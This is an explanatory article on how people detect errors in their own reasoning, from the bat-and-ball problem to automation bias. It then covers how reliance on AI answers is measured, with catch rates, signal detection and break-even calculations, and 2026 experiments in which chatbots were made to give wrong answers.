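# How AI assistance affects people's ability to notice and correct errors in reasoning

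## How do people notice errors in their own reasoning?

Error detection is noticing that an answer, whether one's own or someone else's, may be wrong. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition, which covers how people monitor their own thinking and decide whether to check, revise or stop. Much of this monitoring depends on feelings. People doubt an answer that took them a long time to reach and feel uneasy when two facts conflict, and this uncertainty leads them to look again.

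Noticing errors in reasoning matters more in practice since people began to use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. An LLM can write a polished answer within seconds, whether or not the answer is right, and the user then has to judge reasoning that they did not do. How well people manage this depends partly on how they catch mistakes in general, and much of what psychologists know about that comes from short puzzles that people solve alone.

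### The bat-and-ball problem

In the best known of these puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The question is how much the ball costs.

When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who introduced the problem in 2002, explained that the sum "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents" and that 10 cents is about the right size (quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*). A check that takes a few seconds exposes the mistake. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20, which is too much. To correct the answer, one can call the ball's price x. The bat then costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05.

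The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick published in 2005, has three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer that a person must reject to reach the right one. The arithmetic is easy. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), a review of how people monitor their own reasoning, says that most people who fail the test have the ability to pass it.

It is less obvious why the check so often fails. Frederick returned to the question with Andrew Meyer in a 2023 paper with 59 new studies and more than 72,000 participants. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes their point that checking the prices of $1.00 and 10 cents takes one addition and one subtraction. The prices add up to $1.10, as they should, but differ by 90 cents instead of the required dollar, so someone who does only the addition will miss the error. Meyer and Frederick suspect that people check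 only roughly and accept an answer that is nearly right. When they shrank the price difference between bat and ball, participants slowed down and the share who solved the problem rose from 14% to 57%. A smaller difference might help because it makes the wrong answer look wrong. If the bat costs only 10 cents more than the ball, subtracting 10 cents from $1.10 prices the ball at $1.00 and leaves 10 cents for the bat, and few people would miss that the bat is now cheaper.

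### From a first answer to a final one

Ackerman and Thompson describe reasoning as work on two levels. A person reads, remembers and calculates on the lower level, while on the upper level they monitor how that work is going and control how much more effort to spend on it. Ackerman and Thompson compare this to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and switches the furnace on or off.

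Before people start solving a problem, they form a quick impression of whether it is solvable, which influences whether they try, ask for help or give up. If they try, a first answer often comes to mind automatically, along with a feeling of rightness, which is how correct the answer feels. In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied this feeling with a two-response procedure. Participants gave the first answer that occurred to them, rated how right it felt, and then reconsidered. The stronger the feeling of rightness, the less time people spent reconsidering and the less often they changed their answers.

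As people keep thinking about a problem, their confidence in each candidate answer tends to rise, while the confidence they require before answering falls. Early on, they give only answers they are confident in, but later some give answers they think have a 20% chance of being right, even when the experimenter allows "I don't know" as a response. They may end up revising their original answer, keeping it, or declining to answer because they don't know enough. People seem to choose the last option less often than they should.

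Thinking longer also helps less than one might expect. In two-response studies, people often keep their first answer after reconsidering, so those who end up right were often right from the start. Ackerman and Thompson call this one of the most surprising results of these studies. Researchers disagree about how often people's first answer to the bat-and-ball problem is right. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* reports that Meyer doubts the high estimates, because participants in an earlier study saw modified versions of the problem repeatedly and may have learned the trick. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, who asked people to think aloud while they solved such problems, gives rates of correct answers without reflection from 20% to 80%, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end.

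A person who gives a wrong answer on the CRT may therefore have felt sure of it, and so had no warning signal. Or they may have felt some doubt but not acted on it, because the doubt was slight or because they didn't care enough about being right to spend the time.

### Do people sense that something is off?

The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued that people usually have some signal that their answer is wrong. In the control version of the bat-and-ball problem, the bat costs $1 rather than $1 more than the ball, so the intuitive answer of 10 cents is correct. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (De Neys et al., 2013) compared people's confidence in their answers to the two versions. Those who wrongly answered 10 cents to the original were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control. On this account, the wrong answer conflicts with something the person half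 knows, and the conflict lowers their confidence. Psychologists call this conflict detection.

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, had already found the same drop on other problems, some where a vivid description tempts people to ignore how common a group is and others where a detailed story seems more likely than one of its own parts. Thompson and Johnson (2014), in *Conflict, metacognition, and analytic thinking*, found that their 103 participants had weaker feelings of rightness on problems with a built-in conflict, whether their cognitive capacity was high or low. But the high-capacity participants adjusted their rethinking more in response to the conflict.

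Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave students in Heidelberg the CRT and a general-knowledge quiz and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. They were more confident in their right CRT answers than in their wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they were about as confident in their wrong CRT answers as in their right quiz answers. In the first of the two studies, students believed they had solved an average of 2.41 of the three CRT problems but had solved only 1.86. On the quiz, they underestimated how well they had done. The doubt that De Neys measured is thus a drop from very high confidence, and a person can feel it and still submit the answer without checking it.

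Researchers also disagree about what people are detecting. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, use the argument that flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow. If people had an intuitive sense of logic, they would sense that the argument is invalid, which would conflict with their belief that roses are flowers. But many people feel that the argument is valid, perhaps because the same terms recur in the premises and the conclusion, so their intuition agrees with their belief. If "roses" is replaced with "humans", the argument has the same form but an absurd conclusion, and the same intuition now conflicts with belief. Earlier studies of such invalid arguments mostly found this reversed pattern, with people faster or more confident on the problems that researchers had classed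 as conflicts.

If Kosourikhina and Handley are right, people sense a disagreement between two of their own intuitions, which often coincides with an error. An error that agrees with everything a person already believes would cause no such disagreement, so the person would not sense it. Ackerman and Thompson do report experiments in which people had a stronger "feeling of error" after wrong answers than after right ones, but the participants could not change their answers, so the experiments could not show whether the feeling would have led to a correction.

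### Fluency as a cue

People infer whether an answer is right from cues, because they can't tell directly. One of the most common cues is fluency, or ease. "Fluency" refers to two different experiences.

People judge their own thinking partly by how easy the material is to read and how easily an answer comes. They judge pronounceable anagrams such as HIWEN to be easier than unpronounceable ones such as HNWEI, although the pronounceable ones are harder to solve. Answers that come to mind quickly bring a strong feeling of rightness and high final confidence, whatever their accuracy. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested whether the speed of entering a response might explain this. In two experiments, they varied how long that step took and found no effect on feelings of rightness or on reflection.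 Feelings of rightness seem to depend on how fast the answer forms in the mind.

Fluency is a sensible cue much of the time, since people tend to answer easy problems quickly and correctly. It misleads when an answer comes quickly for some other reason. The CRT's questions are designed to bring a wrong answer to mind quickly. Experimenters can also create this speed by supplying the answer themselves. In work from 2010 that Ackerman and Thompson review, participants saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether it was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared after 50 milliseconds more often than those that appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were right. Of the older studies, this work comes closest to testing instant answers from a machine. However, the delays were fractions of a second and the solutions were short,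 so applying the result to a chatbot that writes three paragraphs is a large extrapolation. Experiments that vary the wording of AI answers provide a more direct test.

### Own errors, other people's errors and corrections

People seem to be worse at noticing errors in their own reasoning than in somebody else's. Meyer and Frederick told one group of participants that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. They had another group work out the prices from a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle, and most of that group arrived at the same two figures. Then they asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. According to CUHK Business School, hardly anyone who had been given the prices said they did, but three-quarters of those who had produced the same prices themselves maintained that they did.

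Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier found something similar with arguments in 2015. Their participants wrote down reasons for their answers to logic problems and later evaluated reasons that other people had supposedly given, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reports that about half the participants spotted the trick, and that they tended to be the people who had done well on the logic problems. The researchers left them out of the analysis, so the result describes the less attentive half.

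Correcting an error is a separate step from noticing it, and people can fail at it even after being told they are wrong. In eight experiments with 7,766 participants, Meyer and Frederick gave people the bat-and-ball problem with a hint that the answer is not 10 cents. The hint raised the share of correct answers by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many participants, sometimes most, still failed. Meyer and Frederick call people who switch to the correct answer, five cents, after the hint "careless" and those who don't "hopeless". A milder warning, that many people miss this problem, had raised the success rate only from 13% to 23%.

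Stronger help did not work for everyone either. When Meyer and Frederick named the correct figure and asked participants to consider whether it could be the answer, 31% got the problem right. When the instructions said that this figure was the answer and told participants to type it in, 77% did. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) notes that participants had no money at stake and that some may have been joking, though its author doubts that this explains the results. It must explain some of them, because a person who does not copy a number from the screen has probably not read the screen. The "hopeless" group will therefore include such people as well as those who could not do the sum.

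Finding a flaw in a worked solution takes several steps. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* followed high-school students who thought aloud as they worked, and divides the process into reading, analysing, checking, judging and correcting. High-ability students actively looked for errors, while average-ability students relied more on the text of the solution. Someone checking an LLM's answer is in much the same position as these students. Psychologists have begun to adapt the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to this situation. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, participants see each problem with a ready-made answer and only judge whether it is correct.

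### What automation had already taught

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect evidence against it, affected pilots and control-room operators decades before chatbots. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong instruction from the aid. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced the power to idle. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When it failed near the end of the exercise, considerably fewer of them noticed the conflict than when controllers did the job by hand.

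An aid can also hide the evidence of a fault. When a China Airlines aircraft lost power in one engine, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew did not realize how serious the problem was. Once they switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell steeply.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator mostly monitors the system, which is tiring and which people do badly over long stretches. The operator must also take over in rare emergencies, despite getting little practice at the work itself. Bainbridge concluded that such operators need more training than they did before automation. People also check an aid less once they have seen it work well for a long time.

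Bainbridge's operators monitored physical processes, whereas people who use an LLM hand over part of their thinking. This is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using a tool for part of a mental task, as people do with a shopping list or a calculator. Offloading is often sensible, but the hypothesis about LLMs is that an instant, well-worded answer removes the signals that would have prompted a person to check it. People who work out an answer alone may notice that it came slowly, that it clashes with something they know, or that they are still unsure at the end. People who ask an LLM first may notice none of these things, because the answer arrives before they have struggled with the question or formed a view it could contradict, and the text is easy to read.

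The claim that AI reduces "metacognitive friction", the felt resistance that slows acceptance of an answer, so far rests more on argument than on empirical findings. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) traces it to conceptual and narrative papers. Of the 584 empirical studies in the review, 21 dealt with AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review was designed to gather only evidence of harm, so it cannot show how often offloading mental work helps.

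The older psychology findings are also mixed. People are better at finding faults in prices and arguments that come from someone else, so users may check an LLM's answer more strictly than their own reasoning if they treat it as someone else's argument. If they adopt it as their own first thought, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, they will probably defend it as stubbornly as Meyer and Frederick's participants defended their answer of 10 cents.

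## What counts as relying on an AI too much?

Overreliance on an AI means accepting a wrong answer that one could have rejected, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A person who accepts every answer is not necessarily overrelying, because every answer might be right. To measure either problem, researchers have to know which of the AI's answers were right and whether people accepted each one, but many studies have measured something easier instead.

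### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an AI, but trust is an attitude towards a whole system, and people accept or reject its answers one at a time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Someone short of time may follow a system they distrust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-rated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Neither measure shows whether people followed the right recommendations.

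Agreement rates have the same weakness. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven, so the agreement rate is 70%. All ten of the person's decisions are right if they accept the seven right recommendations, but only four are right if they accept the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

When an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate simply by accepting more of what it tells them, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and the judgment of an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. Some also saw how the AI judged the photographs and the specifications separately, some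 saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

Accuracy, which the study calls "appropriate reliance", was 61.8% among people who saw only the AI's verdict and 66.9% among those who saw everything. But those who saw everything overruled a smaller share of the AI's wrong verdicts, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. They were more accurate overall because they also overruled fewer right verdicts, which were three times as common as wrong ones.

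### The catch rate and the false overrule rate

Two separate rates make this visible. The catch rate, q0, is the probability that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong:

q0 = P(person right | AI wrong)

Its counterpart, q1, is the probability that the person ends up right when the AI is right:

q1 = P(person right | AI right)

The false overrule rate, 1 − q1, is the share of the AI's right answers that the person turns into wrong ones. The notation comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which used it to study paid raters.

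Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 answers from an AI, 20 of which are wrong. Reviewer A corrects eight errors but changes eight right answers to wrong ones. Reviewer B corrects four errors and changes four right answers to wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Catch rate (q0) | 40% | 20% |
| Right answers spoiled | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
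| False overrule rate (1 − q1) | 10% | 5% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Reviewers A and B both finish at 80% accuracy, the same as the AI alone, but B catches half as many of the AI's errors as A and spoils half as many of its correct answers. Whether this difference matters depends on what the errors are. If the AI's errors are missed tumours on scans, and the spoiled answers are healthy patients sent for a second scan, a hospital would want A. If every mistake is equally bad, the hospital gains nothing from either reviewer.

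Like accuracy, the catch rate is not useful by itself. On yes-or-no questions, a person who rejects every AI answer has a catch rate of 100%. Studies of ways to reduce overreliance therefore need to report how people respond to right answers too. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) does this for students who receive a mix of flawed and sound writing suggestions.

People can also have a low catch rate without relying on the AI too much, because they may have been unable to reject the wrong answers. Researchers can check this by giving the same questions to people without the AI. If people working alone solve 60% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, and people with the AI solve 40%, the AI users miss a third of the right answers they would otherwise have reached. If people working alone solve only 10%, the AI users would have got most of these questions wrong without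 it too.

When a question has more than two possible answers, someone who suspects an error must also find the right answer to catch it. Meyer and Frederick's "hopeless" participants were warned that 10 cents was wrong but still did not solve the problem, so they would not have raised the catch rate.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Reviewer A might catch more errors than reviewer B because A is better at recognising them, or only because A objects more often. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. In this theory, each answer causes some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when it passes a threshold. Wrong answers cause more suspicion on average, but some right answers cause more than some wrong ones.

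Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong answers cause and the average that right answers cause, in standard deviations. If both kinds of suspicion follow normal curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(q0) − z(1 − q1)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For A, this is z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.03. For B, it is z(0.20) − z(0.05) = −0.84 + 1.64, or about 0.80. A reviewer who could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all would score zero.

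B is somewhat worse at telling errors from right answers and also has a stricter threshold for objecting. With A's threshold, B would catch about six of the 20 errors instead of four, so the threshold accounts for slightly more than half the gap between them. With B's threshold, A would spoil only four right answers, catch five or six errors and get about 81% right. Twenty errors are too few to be sure of any of this. If B had caught one more, B's d′ would have been 0.97, almost the same as A's.

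The same calculation helps explain the used-car experiment. Discrimination was very low in both groups, about 0.31 among people who saw only the verdict and 0.38 among those who saw everything. The groups differed mainly in how willing they were to accept the verdict. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose using signal detection to score job candidates on how well they check an AI's work.

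People can rely on an AI too much and too little at once. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. According to its signal detection model, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong advice and also accepted too little advice overall. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes could easily lead people to accept even less, because it gives them a reason to object more often without indicating which answers are wrong.

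### Measures that use the person's first answer

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a different pair of measures, for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. People rely on the AI appropriately to the extent that both are high.

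These measures show more directly whether advice changed anyone's mind. A person who already had the right answer when the AI gave the same one has not relied on it in any useful sense, but the case still counts towards q1. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they missed good advice.

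The share of right advice that people accept and the share of their own right answers that they keep can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to right advice more often when the AI's explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind a prediction. But people who saw examples were also less likely to stick to their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how examples affect reliance.

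Schemmer's measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at first. Suppose someone thinks the ball costs 10 cents, gets the same answer from a chatbot, then does the sum and finds that it costs five. That person has caught both the AI's error and their own, which q0 counts but neither of Schemmer's measures does. These cases matter a great deal if people notice errors partly through conflict between answers, because there is no conflict when the AI gives the same wrong answer as the person.

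Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on that answer, and that many real decisions do not include one. For example, a person may type a question into a chatbot before thinking about it.

Researchers usually have people answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten experiments reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty used novices, mostly ordinary internet users or crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with what they knew. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review for the main human-computer interaction conference, CHI, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the field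 largely neglects realistic decisions. They also conclude that people need to engage with advice to use it well, and that engaging has a downside. The rates from these experiments are therefore an unreliable guide to how an accountant treats an AI's advice about a client's taxes.

### When checking pays

Let a be the probability that the AI is right. A person who accepts everything is right with probability a. A person who checks is right with probability a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0, which is the AI's right answers that survive the check plus the errors that the person corrects. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from checking:

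(1 − a)·q0 − a·(1 − q1)

The gain is positive only if

q0 / (1 − q1) > a / (1 − a)

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.80/0.20 = 4. Reviewer A's ratio is 0.40/0.10 = 4 and B's is 0.20/0.05 = 4, so both break even.

The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. At 95% accuracy, it must exceed 19, so a reviewer who catches 40% of errors can spoil at most about 2% of right answers. Reviewer A spoils 10%, and so out of 100 answers would correct two of the five errors but spoil nine or ten right answers, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 87% or 88%. With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 70%.

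The people judging car prices fell well short of the break-even point. Their AI was right 75% of the time, so they needed a ratio of 3, but they reached about 1.4 when shown the verdict alone and 1.6 when shown all the extra information. They overruled 30.5% of the verdicts, and about two-thirds of the ones they overruled were right. They would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict.

These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad and checking as free. Suppose instead that an AI error that gets through costs M, a spoiled right answer costs S and checking one answer costs C. Checking is then worthwhile if

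(1 − a)·q0·M − a·(1 − q1)·S > C

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, A becomes useful even with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Measured in spoiled answers, A prevents 0.05 × 0.40 × 10 = 0.20 of harm per answer and causes 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.095. The net benefit is 0.105, so checking is worthwhile as long as the burden of checking each answer is less than about a tenth of the harm of a spoiled answer.

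A sensible reviewer would also adjust their threshold for objecting to suit the stakes. With the same AI and a d′ of 1.03, a reviewer who only wants to maximise accuracy should hardly ever object, and would catch about 1% of the errors. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, the same reviewer, using the best threshold, would catch about 46% of the errors and spoil about 13% of the right answers. You can't tell from the catch rate alone whether a reviewer is careless or has reasonably decided that objecting isn't worth it.

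### Do people weigh these costs?

Researchers used to explain overreliance mostly by cognitive bias or misplaced trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argued that it is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

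People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if medium mazes took more work to check. Other participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could check it by following the line. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where it saved the most effort. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because they also took a lot of work to follow.

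Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a right answer rose from one cent to 50 cents. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people will reject an error once they can see it.

These experiments are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, but weaker evidence about explanations from an LLM. A line through a wall proves that a route is wrong. An error in a written argument is rarely that easy to see, and finding it may take as much knowledge as answering the question without help. The bonus result also raises a doubt about other laboratory studies, because people who earn nothing extra for being right may accept errors that they would have checked for at work.

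### The case for accepting answers unchecked

If people choose how much to check an AI's answers, they may often be right to check little. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about Shaw and Nave's research on cognitive surrender, accepts that deferring to an AI "may be entirely rational" on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people.

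Slides from a talk at the ORIGen Workshop put the argument in terms of expected value. Let Pm be the person's estimate of the probability that the model is right, Ph their estimate of the probability that they are right, R the reward for a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Relying on the model has an expected value of Pm·R − (1 − Pm)·L, and relying on oneself has an expected value of Ph·R − (1 − Ph)·L. The difference is (Pm − Ph)(R + L). So a person who must choose between the two answers should take whichever is more likely to be right. Higher stakes only strengthen the reason to do so, because a more serious legal problem, for example, increases R + L without making a novice any better at law.

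Berger and colleagues offer some evidence that accepting too little AI advice can reduce accuracy more than accepting too much. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It was about 12 points less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the tie-breakers sided with its right answers far more often than people who received them as advice did. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

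This argument for deference is sound within limits, but it depends on a, the AI's average accuracy. An AI that is right 95% of the time might be right on 99% of 90 easy questions and on 59% of ten hard ones. Reviewer A would lower overall accuracy by checking all 100. If A checked only the ten hard ones, and corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the usual rates, accuracy would rise from 95% to about 96%. Assuming the usual rates is optimistic, because questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for A. A also has to know which questions are hard, and calibrated confidence from the AI could help with that.

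Users may instead judge the AI by how it did on a different task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a student who has an AI correct the grammar of an essay and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. An AI's skill at correcting grammar is weak evidence that it can plan a trip well.

An individual's calculation also leaves out the effect of errors on other people. If a thousand people each misread a tax rule in their own way, some of them will notice, but if they all accept the same wrong answer from one model, none of them can correct the others. Asking a second model may not help much. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, compared with 0.41 between those of a model and a group of people. One user who checks an answer and reports an error can spare many others the same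 mistake, so it may be worth having users check more than they would choose to on their own.

Finally, deferring to an AI is only reasonable while it remains reliable, and people who accept everything have no way of noticing when it gets worse. Peh and colleagues advise test designers to retest the AI alone after any change of model. Routine review is a poor substitute. If the AI's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, its errors would double, but reviewer A's objections would rise only from about 11.5 to 13 per 100 answers, because most of those objections are false alarms. Checking a random sample of 400 answers against the correct ones would show the change much more clearly, with about 40 errors expected instead of 20.

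An organisation also needs to know whether its staff would recognise a bad answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes exercises that test whether people can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. Staff could then keep accepting most answers unchecked, while the organisation recorded how many planted errors they caught.

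## What happens to answers and confidence when the AI is wrong?

Researchers can study the effects of AI errors by planting them in an AI's answers, as a reliance drill does. If they randomly choose when the AI is wrong, they can compare people who received a wrong answer with people who received a correct one or none. Several experiments published in 2026 did this with logic puzzles, science questions and film trivia.

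### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a January preprint, reports three preregistered experiments (with predictions recorded in advance) involving 1,372 people. Participants answered seven problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Most participants had a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside the problem, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way.

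In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked without a chatbot and solved 45.8% of the problems. Another 238 people had one, and solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% (their catch rate) when it was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore reduced correct answers by almost a third compared with working alone.

People with the chatbot solved about 51% of all the problems, more than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. At these rates, a chatbot would need to be right on only about 36% of the problems to raise people's average score, because people find these problems hard on their own.

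People opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. The 73% figure in press reports is an average across all three experiments (73.2%), including a group in the third who earned money for right answers and followed wrong advice less often. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time", slightly more than the 79.8% in the first experiment.

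These follow rates are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because people chose when to open the chat. Someone who has already solved a problem has little reason to ask about it, so the people who asked probably knew less or trusted AI more. The AI's wrong answer was also the one that tempts people without AI. If someone would have given that answer without help, Shaw and Nave still count them as following the AI.

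Access to the chatbot and the timing of its errors were assigned at random, so neither problem affects the drop from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the chatbot made a difference only where people opened it, the drop there was about 27 percentage points (14.3 divided by 0.528). The second experiment supports that assumption, because people who opened the chat at most once did about as well as people without one. The 27-point drop is large, but much smaller than one might expect given that four out of five people followed the wrong answer.

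### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave explain their results by extending dual-process theory, which divides thinking into System 1 (fast intuition) and System 2 (slow deliberation). They add a System 3, reasoning that takes place outside the brain, in an AI. A person can use System 3 to support their own deliberation, which is cognitive offloading, or adopt its answer with minimal scrutiny, which is cognitive surrender. On this theory, a fluent and confident answer weakens the doubt that would otherwise lead the person to deliberate.

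The experiments recorded people's answers, but not how closely they examined the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave count anyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered. That includes people who read the explanation carefully, tried to check it and found it convincing. Automation bias would produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers. Shaw and Nave distinguish the two by saying that automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI. But seven puzzles in one sitting are not enough to reveal a disposition.

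Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, did better when the chatbot was wrong and also opened it less often. Once they opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting a wrong answer.

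In the second experiment, only trust predicted who followed the chatbot, although all three traits did when Shaw and Nave pooled their data. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied heavily on the chatbot.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment tested whether hurrying people makes them more dependent on the AI. Of its 485 participants, 228 had only 30 seconds per problem. On the one problem that each person did without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The drop was somewhat smaller among people who opened the chat at least twice. When the chatbot was right, they solved 80.0% of problems without the limit and 71.3% with it. When it was wrong, they solved 20.4% and 12.1%. Hurried people whose chatbot was right did better than unhurried people without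 a chatbot. The limit did not seem to make people follow wrong advice more often (72.3% with it, 74.6% without), but it left them less time to work out the right answer if they rejected the chatbot's.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were not just rejecting more of its answers overall. Among people who opened the chat, discrimination (d′), a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

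The accuracy figures are less encouraging:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With the bonus and feedback, people solved 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, about the same share as people in the first experiment solved alone. But the same group solved 64.2% without a chatbot, so their accuracy still dropped by about 19 points when the chatbot was wrong. The other group's dropped by about 12. The difference between these drops is uncertain because the figures without a chatbot come from one problem per person. Still, nothing here suggests that the bonus and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. They made people better at the problems in general, and people who can solve a problem are better able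 to reject a wrong answer to it.

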